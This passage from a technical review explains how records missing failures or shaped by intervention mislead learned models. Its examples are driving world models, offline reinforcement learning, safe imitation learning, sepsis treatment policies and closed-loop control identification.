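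- The camera car left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by stopping. This was the most common way for both Vista and GEM.
- The gap stopped closing, because the other vehicle kept pace with the camera car or the whole scene froze. Together with the first group, this accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes.
- The other road user changed speed or direction.
- The other road user disappeared. In one scene, Vista made a van vanish just before it would have hit the car.

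The first kind of error is especially bad for planning, because a planner that uses the model to check what happens when the car keeps going gets a video of what happens when it stops.

The neutral model produced false alarms on 8% of 50 calm clips from the accident dataset, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips of routine driving from another dataset, no model exceeded 1%. Even 1% could be a nuisance in continuous use. A car making consecutive four-second predictions would make 900 an hour, and at that rate about nine would falsely predict a collision.

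### How much the accident videos explain

The training and test accidents came from different videos, but both sets were drawn from MM-AU. The 86% therefore measures performance on familiar kinds of footage. The false-alarm test shows that the neutral model doesn't generate a crash whenever the picture looks like an MM-AU video. But the calm clips came from well before each accident, so a model could pass this test just by telling calm scenes from tense ones. A harder test would use near misses, where a collision looks imminent but doesn't happen. The crash clips are also biased, because every tense moment in them ends in a crash.

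The path of the camera car may also have revealed the crash. Each model received the car's position at four moments, the first about 0.8 seconds into the video. When the prediction started half a second before impact, all four positions came from after the collision, when the car may have stopped or been knocked sideways. The researchers smoothed the paths, which would weaken this clue but might not remove it. Vista and GEM received the same clue, but only the neutral model had trained on crashes and could have learned to link such paths with them.

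There is also no version of the neutral model trained without accident videos. The neutral model differs from Vista and GEM in other ways, including the extra weight on road users, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the accident videos. Still, a model is clearly flawed if it generates a safe ending nine times out of ten when a crash is half a second away.

Adding crash videos can teach a model what a collision looks like, but not how often one happens. Adding 660 crash clips to the log of 950 safe overtakes would make 41% of the logged overtakes end in a collision, when the true figure is 5%. Correcting for this requires the real collision rate, which the compiler lost by deleting the failures.

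### Choosing between two plans

Half a second is too late to be useful, because a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time and needs about 14 metres to stop. The researchers therefore also tested whether the models could help choose a plan earlier. These tests used data from outside MM-AU, and the paths were proposals, so they couldn't reveal a crash that had already happened.

In the first test, two driving policies each proposed one plan per scene for 200 scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. The researchers picked scenes where one plan scored above 0.9 out of 1 and the other below 0.2, and each policy had the better plan in 100 of them. A world model generated a video for each plan, and a fixed formula scored the videos for safety, progress and comfort. Plans chosen with Vista averaged 0.637 on the official score, and plans chosen with the neutral model averaged 0.783. Always choosing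 the better plan would have averaged 0.959.

These averages imply that the neutral model led to the right choice in roughly 77–82% of the scenes and Vista in 58–66%, compared with 50% by chance. That is a real improvement, but the neutral model still led to the wrong plan about a fifth of the time, even though one plan was far better than the other in every scene.

The second test used a research van and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. A person drove the van at about 7–14 km/h while someone pulled the dummy across its path, sometimes from behind a parked vehicle. The researchers took ten frames from each of six trials, five before the dummy started to cross and five while the driver was braking for it. For each frame, the choice was to continue or to brake, and the driver's action counted as correct.

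| World model | Correct before the crossing | Correct during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Neutral model | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The 30 frames in each column came from only six trials, so they are much weaker evidence than 30 separate crossings. Even if all six trials went well, the true failure rate could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

The scoring also counted precaution as a mistake. All three of the neutral model's errors were decisions to brake in the last frame before the dummy moved. A careful bus driver slows down before anyone appears, and this test can't show whether a world model would support that. It does show that the neutral model responds to a pedestrian who is already crossing, which Vista often failed to do.

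The neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate each four-second video, so it is still too slow to use in a moving car. It could help check plans or create training examples offline.

### When a biased record makes a policy safer

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a record without failures can make a policy safe even when the stated goal is wrong. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of states, actions and rewards, without letting it act. Many of these methods are pessimistic, meaning they assign low value to actions whose consequences the data don't cover.

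The researchers replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On a simulated hopping leg, the resulting policies often outperformed both cloning and the policy that had produced the data. They also kept the leg upright for longer, although none of the false rewards favoured doing so.

Li and colleagues explain this with a constraint that nobody wrote down. Let r̃ be the false reward and let c(s, a) be 1 for any state and action outside the support of the data, and 0 inside it. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves

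$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi,\tilde r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,c)\le 0$$

where J(π, f) is again the expected total of f over a run. The policy pursues the false reward, but only along paths that stay inside the data. They call this tendency a survival instinct. If every way of staying inside the data is also a good way to behave, the false reward does little harm.

A careful expert's record is close to ideal for a pessimistic learner. The bus driver's log contains no full-speed passes, so the learner would pass slowly even if it were rewarded only for speed. It doesn't need to estimate the danger or, unlike in most inverse constraint learning, know the driver's goals. The familiar drawback is that the car won't back away from a rolling bus, because the log doesn't show that either.

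The same reasoning fails for the 950 successful overtakes. Overtaking is common in that log, so it lies well inside the support and pessimism doesn't discourage it. The theorem assumes that each action's consequences appear in the log as often as they occur in reality, and deleting the collisions breaks that assumption.

Deleting a failed run from the records has a very different effect from cutting it short. Li and colleagues show this in a small grid world where an agent must reach a key without touching lava. They stopped every recorded run that touched lava and let the others continue. Their pessimistic method treated whatever came after an early stop as the worst possible outcome, so it avoided the lava and reached the key under each of the three false rewards. A cloned policy failed because it also copied steps from the short runs.

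Suppose the compiler of the overtaking log does the same and cuts off the 50 bad runs just before impact. Suppose also that an overtake earns 2 points for saved time and that the method subtracts 100 points for reaching a state with no recorded continuation. The average penalty for overtaking is then 0.05 × 100 = 5 points, which is more than the 2 points earned, so the policy waits. If the compiler instead deletes the 50 runs entirely, overtaking earns 2 points with no apparent penalty, so the policy overtakes.

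| What happened to the dangerous cases | What remains in the log | Pessimistic policy | Predictor of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert never tried the action | Nothing | Avoids the action | Has to guess, and tends to guess a safe ending |
| Some attempts failed, and the log cuts them short | Successes and abrupt endings | Avoids the action if failures are frequent or the charge is high | Never sees the harm |
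| Some attempts failed, and the compiler deleted them | Successes only | Takes the action | Predicts safety |
| Some attempts failed, and the log keeps them with labels | Successes and failures | Weighs the risk, if the reward penalises failure | Can learn the risk |

So the survival instinct should have the stronger effect when the danger lies outside the data and the data include a safe route. If an action is common in the data and only its bad outcomes are missing, survivorship bias should have the stronger effect. Those outcomes may be missing because someone deleted them or because treatment prevented them, as in many clinical records.

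Li and colleagues tested the safety claim on a benchmark of simulated robots that must avoid hazards. They removed every step with a safety cost and ran two ordinary pessimistic methods on the rest. These methods performed comparably to the best specialised method for each task, even though the specialised methods used all the data and knew the cost limit. Safety costs were generally low, except on tasks where the robot had to circle near a boundary. Removing single steps leaves the approach to the hazard in the data with nothing after it, much like cutting the run short. The result therefore doesn't show that the methods would be safe on datasets with whole runs removed.

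The effect also disappeared on some datasets. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure, every run lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so bad runs don't end early, and policies trained on false rewards mostly did no better than cloning. Pessimism also helped less when the data came from many different policies, because some of the many ways to stay inside the data were bad. Collecting more varied data to fix imitation can therefore make a policy less safe if the reward is wrong.

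### What to do with a labelled failure

Copying failed runs would teach the failures, so anyone who keeps them in a dataset needs another way to train on them. Several methods start with a small set of runs labelled as bad and a larger unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe runs. They use the bad runs to choose which unlabelled runs to copy.

SafeDICE, from 2023, trains a classifier to distinguish the two sets. In the description that Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) give in *SafeMIL*, the classifier's output determines a ratio equivalent to

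$$\frac{1-\alpha\,\rho_{\text{bad}}/\rho_{\text{mixed}}}{1-\alpha}$$

for each state and action. Here ρ is how often the pair occurs in each set, and α is the assumed share of bad runs in the mixed set. With α at ½, a pair that is equally common in both sets gets a ratio of 1, and one that is twice as common among the bad runs gets 0. SafeDICE then adjusts for what each action leads to later and clones the mixed set with the resulting weights.

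SafeMIL instead learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each state and action by comparing a group of runs from the bad set with a group from the mixed set. Training pushes the average total cost of the bad group above that of the mixed group. Comparing single runs would be unreliable, because a run from the mixed set may be just as unsafe as the bad ones. If 10% of the mixed runs are safe, a randomly chosen group of 64 has a 99.9% chance of containing at least one safe run. SafeMIL then clones the mixed set, giving each run a weight of e^(−cost/β), where a smaller β favours the safe runs more strongly.

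Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated tasks, using 50 bad runs and 200 mixed ones. SafeMIL was safer than the alternatives on all three tasks with a speed limit and on one of three navigation tasks. On another navigation task, circling near a boundary, a simpler method that compared single runs was safer.

The same researchers later argued that SafeDICE depends on an unrealistic assumption. In Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, they point out that it treats every unlabelled run as either safe or as bad as the labelled ones, whereas real runs vary in how unsafe they are. Their new method estimates the future cost Q of an action and trains the policy π to minimise

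$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi(a\mid s)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big]$$

The first term is ordinary cloning of the mixed set. The second penalises the policy for the harm it is likely to cause from the start of a run, and λ sets the balance between the two. On the same six tasks, OSIL's policies caused the least harm on average, while SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning on most of them. OSIL got worse as the researchers cut the number of bad runs from 50 to 5, presumably because fewer runs show fewer kinds of failure. They didn't include SafeMIL in the comparison.

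Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, separate the two uses of data completely. One network estimates how good each action is, and it learns from successes and collisions. The policy copies actions from successful runs only, with the weight

$$e^{\beta A(s,a)}$$

where A is how much better the action is than the average for that state, according to the first network. An action that led to a collision never becomes an example to copy. It only lowers the weight of similar actions that happened to turn out well.

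This is a sensible design, but the evidence for it is thin. In three simulated rooms, the robot collided in 10.9% of runs with the new method, against 13.1% with ordinary cloning of successes and 14.8% when the researchers simply mixed the collisions in. The first two figures are about 49 and 59 collisions in 450 runs each, a difference that chance could easily explain. The new method also reduced the share of collision examples from a tenth of the data to 1.5% of each batch used to train the first network, so its lead over simple mixing may partly come from that smaller share.

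| Method | What the failures teach | What the policy copies |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDICE | Which actions are typical of bad runs | The mixed set, weighted action by action |
| SafeMIL | A cost for each action | The mixed set, weighted run by run |
| OSIL | A cost and its expected future total | The whole mixed set, with a penalty for expected harm |
| Wang and colleagues | The value of actions near collisions | Successful runs only, weighted by value |

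A risky run can also contain skill worth copying. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, combine slow, safe demonstrations with fast, risky ones. Their method looks for a policy that behaves as much like the fast expert as possible while staying inside the support of the safe demonstrations. On a real mobile robot, they used ten runs of each kind, plus 94 unlabelled ones:

| Training method | Goals reached | Time to goal | Time spent too close to obstacles |
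|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the safe runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.8% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0% |

Cloning safe demonstrations thus produced a robot that was slow and still got too close to obstacles, which fits the earlier evidence that small errors carry an imitator away from the expert's path. Ten successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The method also needs the two kinds of demonstration to overlap. If the safe driver never does anything that the fast driver does, the robot can learn little from the fast one.

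None of these methods can start from the bus driver's log alone, because it has no failures to label.

### Careless demonstrations make careless robots

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, built a household simulator that measures the damage a robot does. Each object starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever a force, a temperature or an amount of liquid exceeds what it can tolerate. For mechanical damage, the loss at each step is

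$$d=\Lambda\,\max(\text{load}-\text{limit},\,0)$$

where Λ is larger for fragile objects. An egg has a low limit and a high Λ, so a firm grip soon breaks it.

People then controlled the robot remotely to record demonstrations of five tasks, including wiping a counter, lifting an egg and pouring water near electronics. In half the demonstrations, the screen showed each object's health. In the other half, people saw only the ordinary camera view, as in most simulators, and often did damage without noticing.

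Balaji and colleagues trained separate policies on each half of the data and on all of it. They also trained policies on data filtered to remove either every run in which an object's health fell below 95 or only the steps that led to damage. The policies trained with any of this health information completed tasks safely much more often. On the counter-wiping task, the policy trained on all the unfiltered data finished every run, but only 35% of runs safely.

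The difference carried over to a real robot arm, which put a cereal box on a shelf and poured water near a laptop. In 20 trials per policy, the results were:

| Training data | Task completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations made without health information | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| All demonstrations, minus runs with damage | 75% | 65% | 15% |

The completion rates are nearly the same, so counting only finished tasks would not have revealed the problem. The difference in unsafe behaviour, 15 trials against 3, is far too large to be due to chance.

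Deleting failures made the robot safer here, but it hid the danger in the overtaking example. The results differ because the deleted runs would have trained different parts of a system. An actor, the part that copies behaviour, will reproduce a spill if its training data contain one, so it does better without those runs. A judge, the part that predicts consequences or scores plans, needs examples of spills to learn what a careless pour leads to. People who delete failures from the actor's training data should therefore keep a copy for the judge.

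Balaji and colleagues also subtracted the damage measurements from the reward in reinforcement learning. When they retrained an existing policy to move a cup of water, its rate of safe completion rose from 20% to 100%. On the cereal box task, a similar approach raised the rate only from 13% to 33%. A policy trained from scratch to place a plate, without any demonstrations, went from almost 0% to over 80%.

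This judge detects only the kinds of harm its designers described, and they had to set the limits for each object by hand. It would penalise a robot for soaking a laptop, but not for leaving water on the floor where someone might slip.

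## Clinical records in which treatment hides risk

Hospital records contain many deaths, which should make them more informative about danger than a careful bus driver's log, but treatment removes some of the evidence. Doctors give the most treatment to the patients they worry about most, and this prevents some of the deaths that would have shown why they worried.

### Pneumonia and asthma

A model from 1997 predicted which hospital patients with pneumonia would die, and its developers wanted to use it to find patients who could safely go home. In the records, patients who also had asthma were less likely to die than the others. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimates that their odds of death were 20% lower in records from 78 US hospitals, after adjusting for other recorded risk factors.

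Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) explain in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that doctors were more likely to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. This care, rather than any protection from asthma, kept more of them alive. A model trained on such records correctly predicted survival with the usual hospital treatment, but its users needed to know which patients would survive at home without that treatment.

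Lasko and colleagues argue that people applied a sound model to the wrong question, while some later accounts blame machine learning for picking up a misleading pattern. The 1997 researchers had openly assumed that patients with a low risk of dying in hospital would also have a low risk at home, which is false for asthma. In 2015, other researchers spotted the problem using a more interpretable model. They changed the weight for asthma by hand, along with any others that seemed counterintuitive, but this fixes only the weights that somebody recognises as wrong.

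An imitator would probably have correctly admitted patients with asthma, because the doctors it copied did. The mistake was to treat outcomes achieved by the doctors' care as evidence that the patients didn't need it.

### Jumps and dips in the risk of death

Treatment changes recorded death rates in ways that can show where doctors step in. Suppose the untreated risk of death is 3% for each point on some blood test, and a treatment holds the risk at 12%. Doctors should then treat everyone above 4 points. If they wait until 5 because it is a round number, the recorded risk climbs to almost 15% just below 5 and drops to 12% at 5. The drop shows where treatment starts and roughly how much it helps there. If doctors follow the rule only loosely, the recorded risk peaks at a middling score and then falls gradually instead of suddenly.

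Lengerich and colleagues searched for these patterns with a generalized additive model, which gives each measurement its own risk curve and adds the curves together:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_r f_r(x_r)$$

Here p is the probability of death and f_r is the curve for measurement x_r, such as age or blood pressure. They built the curves from decision trees, which can represent sudden jumps that smoother models blur. To test for a jump, they replaced it with a short straight line and checked how much worse the model fitted the data. To find reversals, they looked for places where a curve stops rising and starts to fall. They ignored dips in the middle of a curve, which usually mark the healthy range.

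They applied this to the pneumonia records and to three versions of MIMIC, a collection of intensive care records from one Boston hospital. The versions cover about 25,000, 27,000 and 77,000 hospital stays. In all three, the risk of death rose as blood sodium climbed above the healthy range, then began to fall at about 150 mEq/L. Patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145. In the newest version, which also records treatments, doctors gave more water and electrolytes at the level where the risk starts to fall.

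Creatinine, which rises when the kidneys work poorly, followed a similar pattern. In the newest records, risk peaked at 3–5 mg/dL and then fell sharply, while use of continuous dialysis jumped at 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients with lower creatinine might benefit from the same care, but say prospective studies are needed to establish this. Some people with very high creatinine have long-standing kidney failure and are used to dialysis. They may be less acutely ill than someone whose kidneys have just started to fail, which could also explain part of the fall.

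The curves alone can also be hard to interpret. In the pneumonia records, the risk of death jumped as systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg. An effective treatment started at that threshold should have lowered the risk instead. The jump may still reflect something doctors did, but the curve doesn't show what.

These methods therefore recover part of the expert's reasons by showing which measurement doctors respond to and at what level. They work best when treatment records confirm the guess. They also need some bad outcomes on both sides of the threshold, so they would find nothing in the collision rate of a bus driver who never has a collision.

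### The empty cell

To compare two treatments, researchers need similar patients who received each of them. Statisticians call this requirement positivity. If A is the treatment and S is everything relevant that the record contains about the patient, it requires

$$P(A=a\mid S=s)>0$$

for every treatment a in the comparison and every kind of patient s. Here is an invented set of pneumonia records in which one cell fails the test:

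| Patients | Admitted: deaths / patients | Sent home: deaths / patients |
|---|---|---|
| Mild pneumonia, no asthma | 6 / 300 (2%) | 14 / 700 (2%) |
| Severe pneumonia, no asthma | 140 / 700 (20%) | 30 / 100 (30%) |
| Asthma | 8 / 100 (8%) | no patients |

Among patients without asthma, 14.6% of those admitted died, compared with 5.5% of those sent home. Admission looks dangerous because doctors mostly admitted the severe cases. This is confounding by indication, in which the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. Comparing patients within each row removes the problem if the record contains everything that influenced the doctors, but records are often incomplete.

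The bottom row allows no comparison, just as the bus driver's log gives no collision risk for full-speed passes. A statistical model will still fill the cell with an estimate, which will be reassuringly low if the model assumes that asthma changes the odds of death by the same factor everywhere.

Real tables have far more gaps. ICU-Sepsis is a benchmark built from MIMIC records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It sorts patients into 713 states with 25 treatment options each, for 17,825 cells in total. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) reports that only 2,238 of these cells have the required 21 or more recorded uses. The benchmark fills the other 15,587 by assuming that a rare treatment works as well as the average of the common ones in the same state.

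Alif and colleagues calculated how much this assumption matters. For a lower limit on a policy's survival rate, they assumed that every rare treatment is fatal. For an upper limit, they assumed that every patient who gets one survives, which adds the probability that the policy ever uses one:

| Policy | Rare treatments always fatal | Rare treatments average | Rare treatments always successful |
|---|---|---|---|
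| Best policy that uses only common treatments | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Doctors | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random choice | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

Under the benchmark's default rule, choosing treatments at random looks about as good as following the doctors. Without an assumption about rare treatments, the records are not enough to show that the best policy in the table beats random choice. Only 6.6% of the comparisons involving a policy that uses rare treatments had a definite winner.

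That share rises to 46.3% under the assumption that rare treatments are never better than the average of the common ones, but a doctor who chooses an unusual treatment may have a good reason that isn't in the record. Alif and colleagues also tested their method on simulators where they knew the right answers. With exact data for the common treatments, none of 152,237 definite results on a sepsis simulator was wrong. When they estimated those data from simulated patient records, as anyone building a real benchmark must, about one result in ten was wrong.

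### Judging a policy that nobody followed

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from such records is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London and their colleagues published in 2018. It uses offline reinforcement learning to suggest doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that it was trained on 17,083 MIMIC patients, with each stay cut into four-hour blocks and each block assigned to one of 750 patient states. The whole project used the records of 96,000 US patients, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

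The main evidence for the system was that patients died less often when their doctors' doses matched its suggestions, as Best Practice AI's *Researchers develop a model to provide individualised and clinically interpretable treatment decisions* reports. Doctors may depart from ordinary doses because a patient isn't responding, so a match may partly be a sign of an easier case, which weakens this evidence. A follow-up by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, described their result as showing how reinforcement learning could produce useful recommendations.

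Estimating how well a new policy would do from records of an old one is called off-policy evaluation. A common method gives each patient a weight:

$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose what the doctor chose at step t, and the denominator is the probability that doctors would choose it. The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. If the new policy always recommends one specific treatment, any patient whose doctor disagreed with it even once gets a weight of zero. If the policy and the doctors agree on 40% of decisions, independently each time, only 0.4% of patients still have a nonzero weight after six decisions, or about 9 out of 2,297.

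The effective sample size measures how many patients the estimate really rests on:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals the number of patients when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single patient dominates.

Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, show how misleading the estimates can be when this number is small. They scored survival as +100 and death as −100, and repeated the analysis on 50 random splits of the sepsis data:

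| Policy | Typical estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as recorded | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| One of the three most common treatments | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best average outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Deep Q-learning | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Random treatment had the highest implied survival rate, about 99%, compared with 86% for the doctors. But that estimate was based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. Since most patients in the data survived, an estimate that depends on one or two of them will usually be very high.

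The length of the time blocks used in the analysis also matters. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, recount earlier objections that four-hour blocks can hide rapid changes in a patient's condition. They compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. The ranking of block lengths depended on how they trained the policies, with one-hour and two-hour blocks doing best overall in one of their two set-ups.

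### Cloning common practice

The second and third rows of figures in that table come from a form of behaviour cloning that Matsson and colleagues designed to be easy to read and evaluate. A decision tree uses patients' test results and treatment so far to sort them into groups that doctors treat similarly. The new policy then gives each group its most common treatment, or chooses among the k most common in proportion to how often doctors use them. Because the policy chooses only treatments that doctors commonly use, more of the recorded patients count towards its evaluation.

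They also tested this on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. These patients usually stay on the same drug between visits, so the previous treatment dominated an ordinary tree's predictions, much as the previous action dominates a copycat policy's. The researchers therefore used separate trees to predict whether a patient would switch and which drug they would switch to. The estimated gain from always giving the most common treatment was 1.8 points on a disease activity index, with an effective sample size of 406.

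For sepsis, choosing among the three most common treatments raised estimated survival by just under 2 percentage points compared with the doctors' choices. This estimate is based on far more patients than those for reinforcement learning, but it can have the same bias as the AI Clinician result based on matching doses, because patients who get unusual treatment may be unusually ill in ways the record doesn't capture. Matsson and colleagues assume that the record captures all such differences, but acknowledge that this may be false.

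A policy trained to stay close to doctors' decisions also copies the ones that had another purpose. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, describe what may be an example. High blood lactate is a sign that a patient in shock needs more support, and guidelines recommend using it to guide treatment. But doctors withdraw vasopressors when a dying patient moves to comfort care, and the records don't label those decisions.

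They trained a close imitator of doctors, which saw earlier doses as well as test results, and a second policy that saw only the patient's condition and also learned from outcomes. They then varied only the lactate readings. As lactate rose, the imitator's combined dose of fluid and vasopressors fell by about 15% before partly recovering, while the other policy's dose rose steadily, by about 10%. The imitator still scored better on standard tests, with an error of 0.0098 against 0.0742 and a slightly higher estimated value.

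Comfort care is a plausible cause, but Ren and Liao didn't identify the patients who received it. The two policies differed in several ways, and the imitator may have produced odd outputs when high lactate was paired with doses that doctors had chosen for a lower level. Retraining the imitator without the comfort-care patients would be a more direct test.

### Evidence from patients

The most prominent recent study is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. It examined when to add vasopressin, a second drug for raising blood pressure, to the usual norepinephrine. Lesnick reports that 87% of patients would have received vasopressin under the learned policy, compared with 31% under their doctors, and that the median start would have been four hours after the onset of shock instead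 of five. Patients whose treatment agreed with the policy had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, credit the study with testing its policy on several independent datasets, but find reasons for caution. The analysis left out the antibiotics patients received and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. An unrecorded factor linked to both vasopressin use and death, with a risk ratio of about 1.46 for each, could explain the whole benefit. The training reward also subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for each reduction in norepinephrine, so enough small reductions could outweigh a death.

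The estimated effect in randomised trials is more modest. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that vasopressin and similar drugs reduce the risk of death by 5%, with a confidence interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. Those trials didn't test the learned timing rule, and some earlier analyses suggest that timing matters, so the rule could still be useful.

Research published in 2026 still relies on past records. Zhang, Liang and colleagues used them to study steroid doses in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, and *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* used them for a policy built on a language model.

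None of these studies measured what happened to patients whose doctors followed a learned policy's advice. The AI Clinician has come closest to being used in patient care. According to a study description reproduced by Syfrah, its developers first ran it in "shadow mode", showing batches of anonymised patient data to off-duty doctors. Other experiments tested how its advice affected doctors' prescriptions for written cases.

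The next step was to run it live in four British intensive care units. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* describes a plan to recruit 64 participants and test whether this was feasible before a large randomised trial. AI Analytics' copy of the registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, retrieved in June 2026, lists the study's status as unknown and its last update as February 2023.

According to Scientific American, doctors and nurses at five Johns Hopkins sites used a different kind of sepsis system, called TREWS, in more than 760,000 patient encounters, and the results suggest earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths. But TREWS only warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, and they still decide on the treatment.

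## Industrial records in which good control hides the plant's response

Good control hides how a machine would behave if left alone, much as medical treatment hides how ill patients would have been without it. A good thermostat keeps a house at about 20°C all winter. Its log shows the heater running hardest on the coldest days while the indoor temperature barely changes, so heating appears from a simple correlation to have no effect on indoor temperature.

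In control engineering, the plant is whatever is being controlled, such as a boiler, a ship or a room full of servers. Operators and automatic controllers keep it steady by cancelling disturbances. The better they do this, the less the readings vary. If they follow a strict rule, the control settings change only as the readings change.

### Two plants with the same record

Let x be the distance of a temperature from its target and u the control action. A simple plant follows

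$$x(t+1)=a\,x(t)+b\,u(t)$$

where a is the share of a deviation that remains after one step if nobody acts, and b is the strength of the controls. Suppose the controller always applies the rule u(t) = −k x(t). Substituting this gives

$$x(t+1)=(a-bk)\,x(t)$$

We can therefore estimate a − bk from the record, but not a or b separately. With a = 1.2, b = 1 and k = 0.9, each deviation shrinks to 0.3 of its size at every step. A plant with a = 0.3 and b = 0 would produce the same record.

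Without the controller, a deviation of 1°C in the first plant grows by 20% a step and passes 6°C after ten steps. The second plant settles by itself, and the controls have no effect on it. An engineer who mistook the first plant for the second might switch the controller off to save energy.

Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) give a general version of this example in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*. Adding any number γ to b and γk to a leaves the record unchanged, so the record can't determine a and b, even if k is known. More data doesn't help, because u is still −0.9x at every step. Epidemiologists would call this a failure of positivity, since each value of x comes with only one value of u.

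Many newer methods that design a controller directly from recorded data have the same difficulty. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists a rank condition among the requirements of these methods. In this example, the condition means that the recorded values of u must not be a fixed multiple of the values of x.

An imitator that copies the rule u = −0.9x will control the first plant well, but problems arise when someone uses the log to improve the rule or to predict what a different rule would do.

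### Adding a test signal

A small extra signal d, chosen independently of the readings, can separate the two plants. The control action becomes −kx + d, so

$$x(t+1)=(a-bk)\,x(t)+b\,d(t)$$

A push of 0.1 moves the next reading by 0.1 in the first plant and has no effect in the second. The push resembles the noise added to demonstrations, but it is meant to measure the plant.

The test signal can be much smaller than the plant's ordinary disturbances. Suppose the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1 and the signal has a standard deviation of 0.1. After N steps, the standard error of the estimate of b is about 1/(0.1√N). With one reading a minute, 10,000 steps take about a week and bring the standard error down to 0.1. That is precise enough to tell b = 1 from b = 0, and the signal raises the variance of x by only 1%.

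A plant with more unknown coefficients needs a more varied signal. Engineers call this requirement persistent excitation. A signal is persistently exciting of order n if the matrix

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\begin{pmatrix} d_{t-1}\\ \vdots\\ d_{t-n}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} d_{t-1} & \cdots & d_{t-n}\end{pmatrix}\right]$$

is positive definite, which means that no fixed weighted sum of n successive values is always zero. A constant push has order 1, because the difference between two successive values is always zero. A sine wave has order 2, because any two successive values determine the next. Independent random values satisfy the condition for every n. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that, for a standard family of linear models, a signal of high enough order makes data from a controlled plant informative enough to identify the model.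 It also shows how to design the signal so that it disturbs the output only within set limits.

Gustavsson and colleagues prove that switching between controllers can also make the plant's response identifiable. If k changes from 0.9 to 0.7, the shrinking factor in the example rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the two equations give b = 1 and a = 1.2. Operators with different habits may create some of this variation unintentionally.

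Sometimes a delay in the controller is enough. If the rule is u(t) = −k x(t−1), a multiplies the latest reading and bk multiplies the one before, so both can be estimated from the record. But this works only if the plant itself doesn't respond to older readings, and the record isn't enough to confirm that.

Gustavsson and colleagues also describe a test on a loaded supertanker. In one run the ship had no automatic steering control, and in the other a simple controller steered while the experimenters added a rudder signal. The two runs produced similar models of how the ship responds to its rudder, with similar accuracy. In both models the ship was unstable, yet the variance of its heading was only a quarter as large in the controlled run.

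Feedback alone therefore does not make data uninformative. When the output may vary only by a limited amount, Gustavsson and colleagues recommend controlling the plant as tightly as possible and adding a test signal that uses the remaining allowed variation. Ordinary operating logs usually record tight control without a test signal.

### Copying human operators

Some of the earliest work on behaviour cloning tried to capture the skill of machine operators. The computer scientist Claude Sammut gave the example of container cranes, which some operators control much better than others, and better than automated systems. Much of this skill is subconscious, so asking the operators to explain it has limited value.

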